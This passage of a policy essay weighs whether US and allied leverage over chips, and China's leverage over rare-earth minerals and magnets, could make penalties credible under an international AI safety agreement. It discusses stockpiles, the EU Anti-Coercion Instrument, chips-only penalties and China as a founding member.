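Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, replies that the United States has the stronger weapons, including the dollar, jet engines and chip technology, but won't accept the losses from using them. He points to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which stopped its main operations within weeks of losing American parts in 2018. That example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because ZTE was one company and China had not yet passed the export law under which it now licenses mineral exports.

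More recent events support Fishman's view better. *Beijing hold'em*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), says China paused its October 2025 rules because the United States quickly escalated in return. In October 2026, ECFR's *Stable decoupling* described Washington as negotiating with Beijing while still restricting Chinese investment and technology. A month later, BIS issued its rule on renting chips abroad. China's leverage has affected which restrictions the United States keeps but has not stopped it from imposing new ones.

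A bigger obstacle for an AI agreement is that slowing down a technology with military uses is a much larger concession than speeding up magnet licences. Farrell also doubted that very powerful AI was close, but rapid progress since 2025 has weakened that part of his case. Faster progress gives an agreement's members more reason to hold out, but also gives a non-member more reason to refuse.

### Will the leverage wear out?

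Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, expects China's mineral leverage to fade and American chip leverage to last. A mineral cut-off raises prices, which attracts investors and public money to new refineries, so each cut-off weakens the next. Chips improve with every generation, so a country without access to the best ones has to match a standard that keeps rising. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* adds that refining rare earths is dirty and painstaking but less complex than making advanced chips, and that the United States was the biggest supplier until the 1980s. If they are right, members of an AI agreement could make their penalties credible by waiting for China's mineral leverage to fade.

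Japan's success in reducing its dependence after 2010 supports this view. Camba is less convincing when he argues that a rare-earth ban would hurt Chinese manufacturers by raising prices at home. He cites a 40% rise in the Chinese price of neodymium and praseodymium in August 2025, but export limits usually leave more metal inside China, and the heavy rare earths that need export licences are far cheaper there than in Europe.

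China can also slow the search for alternatives. Teer notes that it raised exports again in late 2025 instead of cutting them to zero, which would have set off an all-out search. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, describes the controls as carefully calibrated. If the current controls lose their force, China could restrict other materials. Teer counts at least nine more for which China does over 70% of the mining or refining, including cobalt and manganese.

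The truce may also discourage new suppliers. In S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026), industry experts warned that easier Chinese exports could threaten billions of dollars of U.S. government investment. Fishman writes that a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production, though he thinks the United States and its allies need only enough supply to break China's monopoly.

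Camba expects heavy rare earths, which gave China its leverage over magnets, to be slow to replace. That leverage will probably weaken, but too late to help an AI agreement that governments want within the next few years.

### Can mutual dependence support an agreement?

In February 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of "mutually assured disruption" between the United States and China. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026), in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, think this condition now restrains both governments. China matched each American step in 2025, and both sides then suspended their newest measures without repealing them. Natalucci and Rebucci reason that if the United States alone had real leverage, China would have given way and its retaliation would have been symbolic.

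They also counted how often companies mentioned each country's export restrictions on earnings calls. Companies mentioned American restrictions much more often until late 2024, but by the end of 2025 the gap had shrunk to single-digit percentage points. This shows that companies worried about both governments' restrictions, but it doesn't show that either government held back out of fear.

An agreement could use this dependence to give each side a reason to keep its promises. An opinion column in Gulf Times argues that China has a strong incentive to keep rare earths flowing while it relies on American chips, AI models and finance, and that the United States loses this advantage if it cuts off technology. Fishman makes a similar point about Taiwan, writing that if the United States wants to deter an invasion, it should make China more dependent on its technology and keep the threat of a cut-off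 in reserve.

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under President Biden, rejects that approach in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI and wants tighter export controls to widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expects China to accept and obey limits only if it is far behind and fears being caught. His article does not discuss minerals, but closing every loophole in the chip restrictions would give China a stronger reason to retaliate than it had in October 2025.

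Mutual dependence also makes enforcement harder because a country that breaks the agreement can use its own leverage to deter punishment. If China secretly trained a forbidden model and the other members stopped selling it chips, it could stop selling them magnets, just as it could if it had done nothing wrong. Natalucci and Rebucci expect disputes to end in "de-escalation rather than victory or settlement". That may be enough in a trade dispute, but enforcing an AI agreement requires the forbidden training to stop.

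### What the chip restrictions cannot show

Fishman classes the chip restrictions as an attempt to weaken a rival by denying it technology, rather than to change its behaviour. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said their aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". They were not a penalty for staying out of an agreement, and China could not have ended them by adopting safety rules, so it had little to gain by giving way. Its resistance is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if an agreement's members offered to sell it chips in return for joining.

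American concessions are also an imperfect guide to how the members would behave. In 2025 the United States was weighing a limit on software against keeping car factories running. It acted alone, and it was not defending an agreement it considered vital to its safety.

Two episodes come closer to testing whether China responds to conditional pressure, because each involved a condition that the other side could meet. In May 2025 the United States restricted chip-design software partly to get magnets, and the two governments then traded one for the other. In October 2026 France and Germany said they were ready for a trade conflict if EU-China talks failed. The agreement that followed included limits on Chinese exports of hybrid cars and progress on rare-earth licences for Europe, according to Steptoe's *EU Momentum For Economic Security Tools Grows* (2026). The EU also made progress on licences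 for its own dual-use exports to China, so this was an exchange too. China can respond to conditional pressure, at least when the demands are modest.

Some proposals for AI agreements would restrict chip sales both to deny adversaries the technology and to penalize noncompliance. The Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would reward compliance with access to chips, but its stated main aim is to limit the ability of adversaries, China in particular, to buy or build the most advanced ones. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that complying would ever get them access. To make the offer believable, members would have to specify which chips they would sell and after which inspections, and the United States would have to give up part of the lead that the restrictions protect.

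McGuire writes that at the only official US–China dialogue on AI safety, in 2024, American experts described the risks they thought both countries faced, while Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. He takes this as a sign of bad faith, but it might also mean that China would make concessions in return for access to chips.

### Stockpiles and shared reserves

A reserve would have helped most during the 2025 magnet shortage. In May and June, American buyers received about 770 tonnes fewer Chinese magnets than normal, a shortfall that a reserve of two months' supply would have covered. With that reserve, the United States might never have restricted sales of chip-design software to China to get magnets, restrictions it later lifted in exchange for them.

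But the reserve would have needed to hold finished magnets, because American factories make very few. A store of dysprosium metal would not have restarted a Ford assembly line. Manufacturers know which shapes and grades they need, so it makes sense for them to hold the stock. Hyundai and Kia keep about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars, according to Camba. Governments could pay other manufacturers to do the same, as Japan does.

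Reserves look cheap by the IEA's cost estimates, but Teer warns that national stockpiles such as America's Project Vault can worsen scarcity if every country buys at once and then serves its own industry first. China has also kept exports low enough to make stockpiling difficult.

An AI agreement could address part of this problem by requiring members to build a joint mineral reserve before they impose any penalty, and by giving first claim on it to any member that China cuts off. Without such a rule, a country targeted alone, like the one in the worked example, would still have reason to leave. Reserves run out, so members would also need new refineries. Teer proposes a price floor like the Pentagon's guarantee for MP Materials, but shared among allies. Taxpayers would bear the cost at first, and manufacturers would later pay more for their materials.

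### Answering pressure on one member together

The EU already has a law to counter economic coercion, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which has been in force since 27 December 2023, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* traces the idea to American tariffs and sanctions threats during Trump's first term, but the immediate trigger came in 2021, when China restricted trade with Lithuania over Lithuania's ties with Taiwan.

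The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument lets the EU respond to economic coercion by limiting trade and investment or barring foreign companies from public contracts. At its most severe, it could close off a market of 450 million people. An explainer in the San Mateo Daily Journal quotes the European Commission as saying that it works best if the EU never has to use it.

By May 2026 the EU had threatened to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument but had never used it. It threatened the United States during trade talks in the summer of 2025, and later China over rare earths, according to Private Banker International. In January 2026 several European governments considered using the instrument when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries in the dispute over Greenland. He withdrew the threat, which GPPi, a Berlin think tank, takes as a sign that he responds to pressure. But the EU was also preparing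 tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and many Americans opposed the Greenland threat, so it is hard to say how much the instrument contributed.

The law has not deterred China, which restricted magnets in April 2025 and banned exports to 14 European organisations in July 2026, both after the law took effect. One reason may be that the law's procedure takes at least six months, while the United States and China settled the magnet dispute in about three. The EU took only four months to drop sanctions on a Chinese company, reportedly to help the German coatings firm Sindlhauser.

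The EU's anti-coercion instrument came into force almost five months after China stopped selling gallium to the Netherlands. Had it existed earlier, the EU could have threatened to respond on the Dutch government's behalf. The EU would first have had to establish that China's action was coercion, even though the published rule applied to every country and did not mention the Netherlands.

In October 2026, European leaders asked for a "killer switch", a tool for imposing tariffs or quotas at short notice. The Straits Times' *Why a 'killer switch' to tackle Europe's trade issues with China* (2026) reports that the tool might also be used to respond to cut-offs of critical supplies, but that it has no legal text and many governments may resist giving Brussels that power. In November, China threatened to retaliate over the plan, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls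 trade "kill-switch"* (2026).

Members of an AI agreement would face the same problem, since a joint response is credible only if countries China hasn't retaliated against are willing to join a trade war. Compensation might persuade some of them. The EU is reportedly developing a "solidarity instrument" to help companies find other suppliers and absorb the cost of retaliation. It would need money while governments are arguing over the EU's next long-term budget, according to Global Times' *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China*.

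### Penalties limited to chips

A chips-only penalty gives a non-member less to retaliate against than a ban on all products made with uncertified AI. China's record somewhat supports keeping penalties narrow. Its mineral controls of 2023 and 2024 did limited damage, and it restricted magnets only after the U.S. tariffs of April 2025. If Washington had restricted only chips that spring, the magnet shortage might not have happened, or might have come later.

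That protection may no longer exist. China answered the Affiliates Rule with its widest retaliatory package so far, even though the rule concerned blacklisted companies rather than trade in general. By then it had seen what a magnet shortage could achieve. China has so far only threatened to retaliate against the November 2026 rule on renting chips.

A chips-only penalty also puts little pressure on countries that don't build advanced AI, and smuggling weakens it. Camba cites a median estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, or 6–10% of its AI computing power. The penalty would still hurt China now, because Chinese producers will make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, according to McGuire. But Natalucci and Rebucci think China could be making its own advanced design software and lithography machines in five to ten years.

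Members could also withhold AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before any foreigner could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But Andrade points out that Chinese companies already sell access to their own models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, so a country that lost access to American models could still buy similar ones.

### Penalising only countries without counter-leverage

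Another option is to penalise only countries that cannot retaliate much. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States dropped in 2025, went partway towards this by sorting countries into three tiers and giving 18 close allies preferential access to chips. Under this approach, the United States would have sold China advanced chips from the start. China might then never have imposed its 2023 licensing requirements on gallium and germanium, but it would have had the chips without accepting any limits on its AI.

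It is also hard to know in advance who lacks leverage. Fishman believes American officials misjudged Iran, which disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 with cheap drones and missiles and drove up energy prices.

Members of an AI agreement need help with minerals from some of the countries they are likely to penalise. Teer wants Europe and its partners to recruit Malaysia, Brazil and Indonesia for a minerals coalition, and all three now face American licensing for advanced chips under BIS's November rule. Malaysia already hosts the Lynas refinery, one of the few sources of heavy rare earths outside China. Penalising Malaysia over AI could delay the supplies that members need to make penalties against China credible.

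### China as a founding member

The remaining option is to include China from the start. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests building a system of restraint around the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) predicts that other countries will have a strong incentive to follow if those two adopt rules that also determine who can sell AI in their markets. The two countries could then agree in advance that if one breaks the rules, the other may withhold chips or minerals.

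The truce already works a little like this, since the Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 rules are both on hold until the same day. A founding agreement could add a list of permitted penalties and a notice period. In 2025, these terms would have prevented BIS from issuing the Affiliates Rule days after trade talks, and China from answering with a package that few foreign companies expected. The United States would have to give up chip restrictions as a way of holding China back, and China would have to accept inspections. McGuire thinks China would probably break any agreement and that nobody could verify its compliance.

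*The Closing Window* partly answers this by arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish a violation. The founders could also begin with steps that need no trade penalties. Andrade suggests common methods for testing dangerous capabilities and a hotline for incidents involving AI in military command systems. Scher and colleagues propose transparency and confidence-building before the full limits apply.

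Trade penalties may be too slow to enforce an AI agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. A country that loses access to new chips can keep training on those it already has. The magnet shortage took about two months to close European car-parts plants, and McGuire estimates that AI models double in capability every four months. The agreement would therefore need inspectors who could detect a violation early.

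The balance between the two founders would also shift over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040. China could be making its own chip tools by 2036 at the latest if Natalucci and Rebucci are right, and the IEA expects it to still be refining most of the world's rare earths. The United States could therefore spend most of the pause with much less to withhold than China.
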